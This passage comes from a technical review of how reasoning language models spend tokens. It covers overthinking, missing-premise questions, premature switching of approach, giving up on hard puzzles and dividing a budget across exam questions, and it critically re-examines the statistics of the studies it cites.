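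They also counted how often answers changed as the budget grew, and report that changes from right to wrong outnumber changes from wrong to right beyond about 7,000 tokens. These counts don't agree with their accuracy figures. Between 8,000 and 16,000 tokens they list 43 changes from wrong to right and 61 from right to wrong, which should have lowered accuracy, but accuracy rose from 53.8% to 54.9%, so the 7,000-token crossover is unreliable. Their reading of 80 cases is more useful. In about two-thirds of them, the model explicitly reconsidered a right answer and rejected it. On one counting problem, it reached the correct answer of 220, wrote that it might have counted some cases twice, and changed its answer to 198.

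### How often a right answer gets lost

To find out whether such cases are common, an experimenter should start from a right answer and let the model continue several times. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, did this with a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs. They selected 379 points at which the model already had the right answer to a MATH-500 problem, without looking at how the original trace ended, and generated four new continuations from each.

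Continuing to think lowered accuracy by an average of 3.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 5.2). At 348 of the 379 points, all four continuations kept the right answer. The losses came mostly from a few problems on which the model was unstable.

They write the value of continuing as

Φ − π − λK

Here π is the chance that the model's answer would be right if it stopped now, Φ is the chance that its final answer will be right if it continues, K is the expected number of further tokens, and λ is the penalty per token. At the 379 points, π is 1, so continuing is a mistake even when λ is zero.

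The model, however, can't check its answer against an answer key. Suppose its answer is right with probability q, continuing loses a right answer 3.6% of the time, and continuing repairs a wrong answer 30% of the time (an invented figure). With no penalty for extra tokens, continuing raises expected accuracy when 0.3(1 − q) is greater than 0.036q, which holds for any q below about 89%. A penalty of 0.01 for the extra tokens lowers the threshold to 86%. A model that continued only when q was below the threshold would still lose some right answers. Harmful overthinking in a single run is therefore compatible with an optimal policy, and only an average loss across all the cases the model can't distinguish is evidence that the policy isn't optimal.

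By that standard the small models did fairly well. When Zhou, Rong and Lin followed the same traces from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens, their accuracy rose by 8.5 points. Accuracy among traces still running fell by 8.3 points over that range because easier problems dropped out, as in Carlon and colleagues' data. The pattern was the same for every model whose curve declined.

In another experiment, they inserted a sentence at 90 of the points saying that the model had made an error and giving a wrong answer as the correct one. The model was right only 32.2% of the time when forced to answer immediately, but 93.6% of the time when allowed to continue, compared with 94.4% without the false hint. An answer forced from a partial trace can therefore be misleading, because the model might not have settled on it, and later reasoning can correct errors as well as introduce them.

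This helps explain why estimates of the gain from better stopping differ so much. Using the answer key to decide when to stop, Zhou, Rong and Lin could gain only 1.8 points with the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 2.5 points with a larger one, while Caldarella and colleagues found a gain of 33 points for Qwen3 on the AIME. The studies used different models and problems, but difficulty alone is unlikely to explain the gap, because even on olympiad problems, where the smaller model solved under half, only 3.8% of its traces had a right answer early and a wrong one at the end. Caldarella and colleagues also tested at every line break, while Zhou, Rong and Lin tested every 512 tokens, which leaves far fewer chances to hit the right answer by luck. The smaller estimate of harm is better supported because that study included fresh continuations from the same points, though it covers only mathematics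 and models of up to 8 billion parameters.

### Questions with a missing premise

Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, made questions unanswerable by removing a necessary fact. In one, the model has to work out how far James runs in a week if he runs 60 metres per sprint, without being told how many sprints he runs. The best response is to point out the gap and stop. The table shows each model's average response length in tokens for 582 GSM8K problems, and how often it pointed out the gap and declined to answer.

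| Model | Complete question | Missing premise | Declined to answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o (no reasoning training) | 212 | 202 | 46.9% |
| o1 | 348 | 838 | 55.7% |
| o3-mini | 384 | 1,516 | 23.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5% |

R1 wrote more than twice as much when a question lacked the information needed to answer it as when the question was answerable. Asked only "What is the value of a?", it wrote thousands of tokens and answered 2. The models often identified the missing information early on, but kept rereading the question and guessing what the user meant.

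Newer models still do this. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) reports that leading models declined to answer only 18.6% to 41.4% of questions that lacked necessary information. Ordinary reinforcement learning made a model better at noticing the missing information and at declining, but the model still often answered after noticing it. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested seven reasoning models with a prompt warning that information might be missing. Their traces were at least as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones, and the models again identified the missing information early.

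A user gains nothing from this work, so it counts against *optimal for the user*. It also counts against *weighing costs during the run*, because a model that estimated the benefit of continuing should have put it near zero once it noticed the gap. But it fits *optimal for the training reward* quite well. If every training problem has an answer, declining to answer always scores 0, so an occasional correct guess makes guessing the better policy. With no penalty for tokens, the model also has no reason to set a deadline, so it keeps looking for a reading of the question that makes it solvable. If this account is right, a model should behave better when its training includes unanswerable questions and rewards it for saying that they are unanswerable.

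### What free tokens explain

The lack of a token penalty can also explain harmless repetition. If a second check catches an error on one problem in a thousand, a model with no token penalty should always make the check. On 2 + 3, the check neither helps nor hurts. Training can therefore reinforce a habit of checking without limiting it to difficult problems. That habit could explain R1's extra text. If so, training with a token penalty should cut the useless checks first.

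A lack of token penalties doesn't explain why a model would keep thinking when this lowers its average accuracy, because lower accuracy still reduces reward. A model that regularly does this either overestimates the benefit of more thinking or was trained in a way that favoured something besides correct answers. The training methods mentioned earlier could have the second effect, for example, because they penalise each token of a wrong answer less when the answer is long.

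The experiments on harm are also hard to use as a test of *optimal for the training reward*, because many of the models learned by imitating R1's traces and were not themselves rewarded for correct answers. A small model may copy R1's habit of rechecking without R1's skill at it, and so introduce errors where R1 would have caught them. A fairer test would repeat the 379-point experiment on a model trained mainly with a correctness reward.

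### Do models have a signal for when to stop?

A model could overestimate the value of thinking because it has no information about whether it is finished, or because it has the information and doesn't use it. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, argue for the second possibility. In ordinary generation, the model picks each token at random according to its probabilities. Huang and colleagues instead kept several partial traces going at once and retained those with the highest average log-probability:

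Φ(y) = (1/k) Σ log P(y_i | question, earlier tokens)

This Φ differs from the one above. Here k is the number of tokens so far and P is the probability the model assigned to each one, so a trace scores well if its tokens had high probability throughout. The search returns the first retained trace that reaches the end marker.

Huang and colleagues tested the search on 100 MATH-500 problems with a 7-billion-parameter model from the R1 family. It solved 92% of them using 2,213 reasoning tokens on average, while ordinary generation solved 84% using 3,126. In the confident traces, the end marker tended to be the top-ranked candidate when it appeared. They conclude that models "implicitly know the appropriate time to stop thinking".

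The improvement in accuracy is less impressive than it looks because the ordinary runs used a high randomness setting and a 10,000-token limit. Elsewhere in the paper, the same model scores 91.6% on all 500 problems. The search also changes the whole reasoning trace, not just where it stops, so it shows that the model gives high probability to some short, correct traces, but not that the model can detect partway through an ordinary trace that it has found the answer.

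Their training experiment is stronger evidence that the short traces are usable. In each group of eight training attempts, they replaced two with attempts found by a version of the search. After training, the 7-billion-parameter model solved 93.0% of MATH-500 with 2,141 tokens on average, compared with 92.0% and 3,219 tokens after standard reinforcement learning. After training on enough short traces, the model could therefore produce much shorter traces through ordinary generation with no loss of accuracy.

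More direct evidence comes from probes of the network's internal activity. *ROM* (2026) trained a probe on Qwen3-8B to detect the point where useful reasoning gives way to repetition. The probe scored the end of a correct solution higher than the end of an incorrect one in 89% of random pairs, and the wording of the text did not account for this. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that models carry signals of correctness but do not reliably use them to decide when to stop. *Stop Before You Fail* (2025) found that, even before a model started reasoning, a simple boundary in its internal activity nearly separated the questions it would solve from those it would not.

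A forecast of eventual success isn't enough to decide when to stop. Zhou, Rong and Lin give the example of two traces that each have a 50% chance of ending with the right answer. If the current answer is 75% likely to be right in one and 25% in the other, the model should stop the first and continue the second. The signal in *ROM* is closer to what a stopping rule needs, because it concerns the solution the model has just finished.

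Such signals have proved difficult to turn into a good stopping rule. Zhou, Rong and Lin replayed 44 rules on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, and none raised accuracy while using fewer tokens. One rule, which stopped when successive answers agreed, cut average token use from 2,808 to 1,625 but lowered accuracy from 77.3% to 65.5%. This is worthwhile only if saving a thousand tokens is worth more than about a tenth of a correct answer, ten times the value used in the worked example.

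## Switching approach too early and giving up on the hardest puzzles

A model can also stop too soon when it has no answer yet. It may drop a workable approach for another, or give up on the whole problem.

### Wrong answers contain more switches

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave an early account of premature switching, which they called underthinking, in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*. They collected responses from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview to competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. They then used another language model to divide each response into "thoughts", with a new one starting wherever the approach changed, often at a word such as "alternatively".

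On average, wrong responses had 418% more switches of approach than right ones and 225% more tokens. Per token, the models switched about 1.6 times as often when they got the answer wrong. Hard problems cause both switching and errors, so this doesn't show that the switching did harm.

A model might also switch because none of its ideas would work. To check, Wang and colleagues asked two other models whether each thought could lead to the right answer. More than 70% of wrong responses contained at least one that could. In one such response, QwQ correctly identified two equations as ellipses within 411 tokens, a sound start. It then went through 24 more thoughts in 7,270 tokens and ended with a guess.

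Their underthinking score is the average share of a wrong response that comes after its first correct thought:

ξ = (1/N) Σ (1 − T̂_i/T_i)

N is the number of wrong responses, T_i is the length of response i, and T̂_i is the number of tokens up to the end of its first correct thought. A response with no correct thought scores 0. The ellipse response scores 1 − 411/7,681, or about 0.95. On the 2024 AIME, R1 averaged 0.37 and QwQ 0.65.

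These scores depend on judges that make many mistakes. Even though the judges saw the correct answer, they approved 18% of the wrong thoughts in a check on 90 final thoughts. If they erred independently at that rate, a response with only six thoughts, all useless, would have a 70% chance of containing at least one that they called correct.

Wang and colleagues ran a more direct test by discouraging switches. Without retraining the model, they made words such as "alternatively" about 20 times less likely during the first 600 tokens of each thought.

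| Model and test | Switching words per response | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| QwQ, hardest MATH500 problems | 12.6 → 5.7 | 83.1% → 83.7% |
| QwQ, graduate-level science | 21.1 → 7.3 | 57.6% → 59.1% |
| QwQ, AIME 2024 | 16.1 → 13.9 | 38.3% → 44.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, AIME 2024 | 8.2 → 4.5 | 61.4% → 64.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, AIME 2024 | 13.8 → 5.7 | 73.8% → 74.8% |

Accuracy rose every time, but it rose most where the penalty removed the fewest switches. The penalty removed more than half of R1's switches, and R1's accuracy rose by one point, which could be chance. Most of R1's switches therefore seem to have done little harm. A prompt asking R1 to finish every idea lowered its accuracy slightly, to 72.4%.

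### The marginal value theorem

Biologists have a theory of when to leave one place for another. In *Optimal foraging, the marginal value theorem* (1976), the ecologist Eric Charnov considered an animal that feeds in patches, such as a bird picking berries. The bird gets fewer berries per minute as it empties a bush, but flying to the next bush takes time. If g(t) is the number of berries it has after t minutes at a bush and τ is the average flight time, its overall rate is g(t)/(t + τ). That rate is highest when the bird leaves at the time t* for which

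g′(t*) = g(t*)/(t* + τ)

The left side is what the bird gains per minute by staying a little longer, and the right side is its average rate over the whole trip, including the flight. The bird should leave when its gain per minute falls to that average, even if plenty of berries remain. It should stay longer when bushes are far apart and leave sooner when the other bushes are rich.

A reasoning model needs only one right answer, so what corresponds to the berries is the chance that the next few tokens will produce that answer. Suppose that 30% of approaches to a problem work, that a working approach takes 1,000 tokens on average to produce the answer, and that setting up a new approach takes 500. If there are always more approaches to try, the fastest policy is to drop each one after about 1,000 tokens without success. If setup took 2,000 tokens, the model should drop each one after about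 1,700.

Under the 1,000-token policy, about 14% of the dropped approaches would have worked. A run that fails after dropping ten approaches has a 77% chance of having dropped at least one that would have worked, even though the policy is the best available. So finding a correct thought in over 70% of wrong responses would not show that the models switched too early, even if the judges had made no mistakes.

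To show that a model switched approach too early, an experimenter has to compare staying with switching from the same point. The experimenter copies the trace at the moment of the switch, makes some copies continue with the old approach, lets the others switch, and gives both groups the same number of further tokens. The switch was premature if the copies that stayed reach the right answer more often. The copies that switched have to run to the end, because a model can return to an idea it dropped earlier that is still in its trace.

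### Staying only with promising approaches

If some switches are sensible, blocking all of them should help less than blocking only the bad ones. *SmartSwitch* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tried to block only the bad ones. When a model switches approach, a separate model scores the thought that was just dropped. If the score is above 0.70, the system returns to the point before the switch and inserts a prompt telling the model that the idea seems promising and that it should explore it further. It does this at most three times per problem.

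SmartSwitch raised the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the R1 family from 28.9% to 40.0% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 31.3% for Wang and colleagues' penalty. When the system intervened at every switch, up to the limit of three, accuracy on the 2025 AIME fell from 20.0% to 18.9%. This model's typical early switch was therefore probably not premature, unless the inserted prompt itself lowered accuracy.

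The gains from SmartSwitch are doubtful. With a threshold of 0.69 or 0.71 instead of 0.70, the small model's score on the 2024 AIME dropped back to 30.0%. QwQ-32B scored 79.5% without SmartSwitch, 86.7% with a threshold of 0.70, and 73.3% with 0.69 or 0.71. If SmartSwitch's scores for thoughts identified the promising ones, such a small change in the threshold should make little difference. The AIME has only 30 problems, so the gains at 0.70 may be largely luck. Zhang and colleagues describe their results as averages over 32 responses per problem, but every SmartSwitch score on the 2024 AIME is a whole number of problems out of 30, which is what a single run would give.

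Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SteadyThought*, came closer to measuring the benefit of staying with an approach. They gave the model the question and one thought it had abandoned, suppressed words such as "wait" and "however", and let it continue to an answer. If the answer was right, they trained the model to prefer that continuation to what it had originally written after the thought.

They trained four models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, on olympiad-level mathematics problems. Average token use on three mathematics benchmarks and one programming benchmark fell by 19% to 35%, and average accuracy rose by 1.9 to 4.0 percentage points. Because accuracy rose while token use fell, the original policies were not optimal for the user, however much the user values saving tokens. Qwen3-8B had the largest average gain, mostly from programming, where its accuracy rose by 11.4 points.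 Its accuracy on the mathematics benchmarks rose by about 1.5 points on average.

It is less clear that better switching caused the improvement. A model that usually solves a problem from scratch will also tend to solve it after reading almost any thought, so a right answer doesn't prove the thought helped. Training on completed solutions may also have taught the models to be brief in general.

*SteadyThought* doesn't compare continuing a trace with starting over, but *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) does, using Mistral's Ministral-3. The restarted runs got as many tokens as the original trace and its continuation combined. In all nine cases that allowed this comparison, continuing the trace succeeded more often, with a median advantage of 31 percentage points. Given enough tokens, restarting also reached the target success rate in 11 of 13 cases, so the partial trace mostly saved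 tokens. However, the 13 traces were unusual because they had reached that target only at the last point measured, so continuing a typical dropped approach probably helps less.

### Switching categories in a word-listing task

Some evidence from language models' activations suggests that they switch when a patch runs low. Leckie, Todd and Foster (2026), in *Signatures of Semantic Search in the Activations of Large Language Models*, asked five open models to name as many animals as they could. The models listed related animals together, such as sea creatures, and then jumped to another group, as people do in this task.

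For four of the models, the researchers could use activity in the intermediate layers to estimate which words the model was likely to produce. Among the 25 strongest candidates, they counted the animals from the current category that the model had not yet named. As this count fell, the probability of switching categories rose sharply. In every model except Qwen, the count predicted switches better than the total number of animals remaining in the category.

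The network's activity also built up along a particular direction before a switch. Pushing Gemma-2-9B's activity along that direction at one layer raised its switching rate from 29% to 70%, and pushing it the other way lowered the rate to 7%. The models therefore have an internal signal that influences when they switch.

Depletion is only half of the marginal value theorem, which also takes into account what other patches offer. A forager that ignored other patches and left whenever its own was nearly empty would produce the same result. To test the other half, Leckie and colleagues would have to make the other categories richer, or switching harder, and see whether the models left a category at a different point. The task is also very different from solving a mathematics problem, because any animal the models had not yet named was a right answer. The models had at most 9 billion parameters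 and wrote no reasoning trace.

### *The Illusion of Thinking*

The best-known evidence that models give up on whole problems comes from *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). The Apple team tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose size they could increase step by step.

| Puzzle | Task | Moves needed at size N |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tower of Hanoi | Move N disks to another peg, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one | 2^N − 1 |
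| Checker Jumping | Make N red and N blue checkers change places by sliding and jumping forwards | (N + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | Ferry N actors and their N agents across a river; no actor may be with another's agent unless their own is there | Roughly proportional to N |
| Blocks World | Rearrange N blocks into a given stack, moving only the top block of a stack | Roughly proportional to N |

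Shojaee and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 with versions that did not reason at length, running each model 25 times at each puzzle size. A simulator checked every move, and one illegal move made the whole solution wrong. On small puzzles, the versions without extended reasoning did as well or better and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models were clearly ahead on medium-sized puzzles, but both kinds scored zero on the largest.

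The reasoning models wrote more as the puzzles grew, until the puzzles neared the size at which the models' accuracy collapsed. From there, their traces got shorter, although most were well below the 64,000-token limit. The decline was largest in OpenAI's o3-mini and smallest in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. An earlier study, *Reasoning Effort and Problem Complexity* (2025), fitted rising straight lines to o3-mini's token use on a puzzle, but it plotted only successful attempts, so it could not show a decline in failed attempts.

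When Shojaee and colleagues put a complete algorithm for Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping in the prompt, the models still failed at about the same puzzle sizes, so finding the method was not the main obstacle.

### Output limits and impossible puzzles

Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. The most damaging objection was that Shojaee and colleagues had marked models as failing River Crossing even when the puzzle had no solution, which is the case with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three.

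Lawsen also argued that the models were avoiding very long answers to Tower of Hanoi. One output included the line "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". When Lawsen asked for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, several models did very well in under 5,000 tokens, though there were only a few trials. This suggests that the models had learned the method, but it is a famous one, and writing it down is much easier than carrying out hundreds of moves.

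The output limit itself can't explain the collapse. At Lawsen's estimate of 10 tokens per move, the answer for eight disks takes about 2,550 tokens, and a 64,000-token limit leaves room for 12 or 13 disks. Lawsen acknowledged that most models failed well below that size and suggested that they misjudged how much they could write.

In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues removed the impossible River Crossing puzzles and the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They pointed out that the models mostly failed River Crossing with just three pairs, which takes 11 moves. On Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, the first illegal move typically came around move 50 of 255, so the models made mistakes long before they ran out of tokens.

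*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) repeated parts of the study with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model had to give only a few Hanoi moves at a time, so it didn't need to write one long answer, but it still began to fail at around eight disks. It used more tokens per request as the number of disks rose, then fewer once the puzzle was too hard for it to solve.

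On River Crossing puzzles that have a solution, by contrast, Gemini used few tokens to move 100 pairs across with a four-person boat. It used the most tokens and succeeded least often with four or five pairs and a three-person boat, where very few sequences of moves work. Its effort followed the difficulty of the search rather than the number of moves, as the cost-benefit model predicts for puzzles still worth attempting.

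### Newer models

Newer models still have trouble with long sequences when they can't use tools. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models including Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5 Pro on nine puzzles, including Tower of Hanoi. It reports that performance collapses sharply once a puzzle needs more steps than a model can keep track of. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026), two leading models solved 1% of very deep circuit problems without tools, but 88% when they could write and run code. Users can usually give a model such a tool, so the collapse matters less in practice than it did in 2025.

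Small random mistakes may be enough to cause the collapse. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) asked models for the first moves of a 10-disk Tower of Hanoi with shuffled labels. As the number of moves grew, accuracy fell along the curve expected if small errors accumulated. Errors can also arise in a network's calculations before it chooses a token, so this explanation is consistent with Shojaee and colleagues' finding that R1 still collapsed when they removed the randomness from that choice.

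### Was it right to give up?

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues interpret the shorter traces as a sign that the model recognises a puzzle it can't solve. In a cost-benefit model, quitting at once is the best policy when even the first tokens bring less benefit than the penalty for using them. Each puzzle came in a separate prompt, so quitting did not free any tokens for another puzzle. It therefore made sense only if further work on the same puzzle was no longer worthwhile.

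Giving up might have been optimal on Tower of Hanoi, given the figures for that puzzle. If the first mistake typically comes around move 50, the model gets about 2% of moves wrong. Eight disks take 255 moves, and the chance of getting them all right is 0.6%. In the worked example, the penalty for writing that many moves is 0.026, so the puzzle isn't worth trying. With seven disks, the chance is 7.7% and the penalty is 0.013, so the puzzle is worth trying. A model that tried only when the expected benefit exceeded the penalty would therefore stop at eight disks, close to where Shojaee and colleagues saw accuracy collapse.

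But this assumes that the model can't lower its error rate by working more carefully. Suppose that using ten times as many tokens to check each move reduced mistakes to one in a thousand moves. The chance of solving the eight-disk puzzle would then be 77%, at a cost of 0.26 and well within the token limit, so giving up would be a serious mistake. Whether the model should give up therefore depends on how much the next few thousand tokens would improve its chances, and nobody appears to have measured this at the puzzle sizes where traces get shorter.

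Shojaee and colleagues found that on the largest puzzles, no attempt succeeded, however they divided the tokens among attempts. They also found that with eight or more disks, the solutions Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried in its trace were almost always wrong, whether they came early or late. So the tokens the models used brought almost no benefit. These results don't show what longer traces would have achieved, because accuracy can stay flat over a wide range of trace lengths before it rises.

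Forcing models to continue reasoning, as Ghosal and colleagues did, would be a more direct test, but the available results come from problems that the models could sometimes solve. In *The Markovian Thinker* (2025), for example, small R1-family models lost accuracy as forcing raised their average trace from about 17,000 to 25,000 tokens. Such a loss can't occur on a puzzle that a model always fails, because its accuracy there is already zero.

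Some traces may be short because the model made a mistake, not because it gave up. In an example from *BeyondBench* (2025), a small Qwen model without extended reasoning made an illegal move at step 23 of a seven-disk puzzle, kept going, and claimed at step 63 that every disk had reached its destination. The full solution takes 127 moves. Judged by token count alone, this looks like reduced effort, but the model had lost track of the disks.

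R1's decline is also hard to explain as *optimal for the training reward*. Its reward had no length penalty, so stopping could not raise the expected reward while R1 had room to write and any chance of success. The decline was steepest in o3-mini, whose training reward OpenAI has not published. A penalty on tokens during training could explain the difference, but so could a learned habit of avoiding very long lists.

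Falling effort and frequent switching can also occur together. In *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026), failed runs by Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 101,700 tokens on the easiest of four levels of mathematics problems and 73,900 on the hardest. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed similar declines, while GLM 5.1 and Kimi K2.6 wrote slightly more per problem on the hardest level than on the easiest. Switches per thousand tokens increased as the problems got harder. The paper's simplest interpretation is that models abandon each approach sooner on hard problems.

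The marginal value theorem gives little reason to switch sooner on harder problems. In the earlier example, the best time to drop an approach was after about 1,000 tokens. If only 10% of approaches work instead of 30%, the best time is still about 900 tokens, because the alternatives are worse too. If working approaches take five times as long, it rises to about 2,450. Switching sooner makes sense if dead ends are easier to recognise on hard problems. Otherwise, these models are probably dropping some approaches too early.

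## Dividing one budget among several problems

When several problems share a budget, using a token on one means giving up what it could have gained on another, even if the prompt sets no penalty for using tokens. The prompt can also specify the value of each correct answer. Together, these facts leave little room for the objection that any amount of effort is optimal for some ratio of the value of a correct answer to the value of a token.

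If the response curves are smooth, the best division gives every problem the same value-weighted marginal return, as derived earlier. But on many questions the solver earns nothing until it finishes the work, so the curves look more like a single step. Dividing the budget then becomes a knapsack problem, which means choosing the most valuable set of items that fits within a fixed capacity. Here the capacity is the token budget, and each question is an item whose weight is the number of tokens it needs and whose value is its points.

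Suppose an exam has three questions and a budget of 10,000 tokens. The first question is worth 3 points and needs 8,000 tokens, the second is worth 10 and needs 4,000, and the third is worth 12 and needs 6,000. A solver that works through them in order earns only 3 points, because the remaining 2,000 tokens aren't enough for either of the other questions. A solver that skips the first question can answer both of the others and earn 22 points.

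Choosing the questions with the most points per token usually works well, but not always. A 1-point question that needs 500 tokens gives more points per token than an 18-point question that needs the entire 10,000-token budget, but answering it leaves too few tokens for the 18-point question. A real solver also has to guess how many tokens each question needs and whether it can solve it at all.

### Exams with points on every question

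In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave seven reasoning models exams of 5, 10 or 20 competition mathematics questions. The prompt contained all the questions, their points and the total token budget, with an instruction to maximise the score. The model could skip questions, reorder them or come back to them. It wrote a single trace, which the researchers cut off at the budget, and then gave its answers in a separate turn that didn't count towards the budget.

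They used the same 50 sets of questions at each length and changed the order and the points. To measure effort, they split each trace wherever the model mentioned a question by its label. The table shows rank correlations averaged over the seven models. The correlations for position and difficulty come from exams in which every question was worth the same number of points, and those for points come from exams in which each question was worth a random number of points between 1 and 15.

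| | 5 questions | 10 questions | 20 questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Effort and position in the exam | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
| Effort and difficulty | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Effort and points | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Solving order and position | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Solving order and points | −0.03 | −0.09 | −0.07 |

Models mostly worked through the questions in the order given and spent less on the later ones. In the five open models that the researchers ran themselves, the share of questions that got substantial work fell from 80% with 5 questions to 40% with 20. DeepSeek-V4 Flash worked on 4.5 questions on average in exams of 10 and 4.7 in exams of 20. The results were similar for short programming questions, which models solved almost perfectly in the order given (0.99).

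If all questions are worth the same and a model can't tell which are easy, working in order is as good as any other approach to ordering them. Effort could also fall on later questions without a decision to neglect them, because a model that used as many tokens as each question needed until it ran out would show the same pattern.

The figures for difficulty are also ambiguous. Fan and colleagues argue that a model that planned ahead would keep giving more effort to harder questions as the budget tightened, so they read the drop in correlation from 0.33 to 0.11 as a sign that the models react to difficulty only after starting a question. But a good planner with a tight budget would skip the hardest questions, which would also lower the correlation.

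The low correlation between effort and points is harder to justify, because the model doesn't have to estimate the points. Suppose 20 equally difficult questions all have different point values and the budget covers eight of them. If a solver spent its budget on the eight most valuable questions, the rank correlation between effort and points would be about 0.85. Differences in difficulty would lower that figure, but probably not close to 0.11.

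### When models do respond to points

Some of Fan and colleagues' other exams suggest that models take points into account when the values follow a clear trend. In exams that ran from the hardest question to the easiest, with equal points, the correlation between solving order and position averaged 0.57 across the five open models. When points instead rose steadily toward the easier questions, the average fell to 0.23. The correlation fell in all five models, and Qwen3-32B tended to start near the end (−0.25). The questions and their order were the same, so the points must explain the drop. A steady rise may simply be easier to detect than scattered values.

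The two DeepSeek-V4 models, the most capable in the study, adapted less. On the same exams, their correlation stayed near 0.6, and they earned 16 to 19 percentage points less of the available score than when the easy, valuable questions came first.

With 20 questions, telling the open models to plan their budget raised their coverage from 40% to 54%. But they spread their tokens more evenly instead of directing them to valuable questions. The correlation between effort and points fell from 0.16 to 0.08, and the models still worked mostly in order. A hint that they could skip questions also raised coverage, but by less, and a hint to recheck early answers did not help.

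### Did the models pick the wrong questions?

To find out which questions were worth attempting, Fan and colleagues ran each model on every question separately with a limit of 40,960 tokens. They defined a question's value as its points divided by the tokens the model used, or zero if the answer was wrong. They then compared the questions each model worked on in the ten-question exams with an equal number of the highest-value questions.

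The overlap averaged 59%, the same as random choice would give. The overlap with the first questions in the exam was 76%. The model spent about a third of its reasoning tokens on questions it had got wrong even with the large limit.

This measure is noisy because it relies on one attempt per question. The exams in this comparison ran from easy to hard, so a model that favoured the early questions should have picked ones that needed few tokens and done better than chance. It didn't, which suggests that either the benchmark's difficulty ratings or a single attempt is a poor guide to how many tokens a particular model needs for a question. The definition of substantial work may also have lowered the overlap, because it counted a question only if the model spent at least 200 tokens on it or returned to it. This leaves out questions the model solved very quickly, which often give the best return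 for the tokens spent.

A comparison with equal shares avoids these problems. As a baseline, Fan and colleagues gave each question its own prompt and an equal share of the budget. With five questions, the models scored 2.6 percentage points higher when they divided the budget themselves. With ten questions there was little difference, and with twenty all seven models scored lower than the baseline, by 5.0 points on average. Some of that loss may come from having many questions in one prompt rather than from poor division. Even so, a model that allocated well should comfortably beat equal shares when the budget is tight, because equal shares leave too little for any question that needs sustained work.

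### Comparing models with hindsight

In *R³-Bench*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked how many problems a model could have solved by dividing the same budget better. Each contest has six one-point problems: three usually need short answers, two medium-length answers and one a long answer. There are 50 contests each in mathematics, competitive programming and abstract puzzles. Models attempted them either with a token budget and no tools, or as agents with a budget of tool actions. The budget was 20% or 80% of what the same model used on average without a limit.

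They also ran every problem alone at five budget levels, five times at each level, to get a rough response curve. An offline procedure that they call an oracle uses these curves to choose a level for each problem, or to skip it, so as to maximise the expected number of correct answers within the contest budget. With six options for each of six problems, it can check all 46,656 combinations.

The oracle scored higher than the model in 71 of 72 comparisons and tied it in the other. With token budgets, the average gap was 1.16 correct answers out of six. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, solved 1.38 programming problems per contest on the 20% budget, compared with 3.12 for the oracle.

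The oracle uses the model's results on each problem at each level, whereas the model has to decide after reading only the problem statements. Even a perfectly rational solver with the model's information would usually fall short of the oracle, so such a gap doesn't show that the model made bad decisions. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and call the gap diagnostic headroom.

Luck also inflates the oracle's predicted score. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each of six problems, whatever its budget. The 80% budget is enough to use either of the two lowest levels on every problem. If the oracle always picks the level with the higher measured success rate, the rates it picks average 62%, because each is measured from only five runs. Its predicted score would then be 3.7 correct answers, although no allocation could average more than 3. Problems that a model always or never solves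 don't have this bias, so the actual effect is probably smaller, but it could still account for a good part of the average gap.

Some of the published scores also don't fit the procedure. On the 20% budget, the lowest level takes 5% of normal use, so the oracle can choose at most four problems, but three of its scores with token budgets are above 4, the highest being 4.30. Perhaps the calculation counted the tokens each run used instead of its full limit. Wang and colleagues report averages over five runs, yet 70 of the 72 contest scores are multiples of 0.02, which is what a single run of 50 contests would produce. These discrepancies make the size of the gap uncertain, though its direction is believable.

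Their comparison with equal shares is weaker than Fan and colleagues' because it also uses hindsight. A problem counts as solved if any of its 25 separate runs succeeded using no more than a sixth of the contest budget. Even if only ten runs stayed within that limit, a problem the model solves in 10% of runs would count as solved 65% of the time.

The effect of position doesn't depend on the oracle. Wang and colleagues shuffled the problems without regard to difficulty, and without tools, every model was less accurate on the sixth problem than on the first at both budgets. On the 20% budget, the models used between 21% and 53% of the tokens on the first problem, where an equal share would be 17%.

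### What went wrong in the contests

Ten annotators read the runs and assigned a main cause to each problem that the oracle chose but the model missed. At the 20% budget, the most common cause for four of the six models was having spent the budget on other problems, which accounted for 42% of GLM-5.2's misses and 95% of Hy-3's. This label shows where the agent's actions went, but not that the agent could have known they would be wasted.

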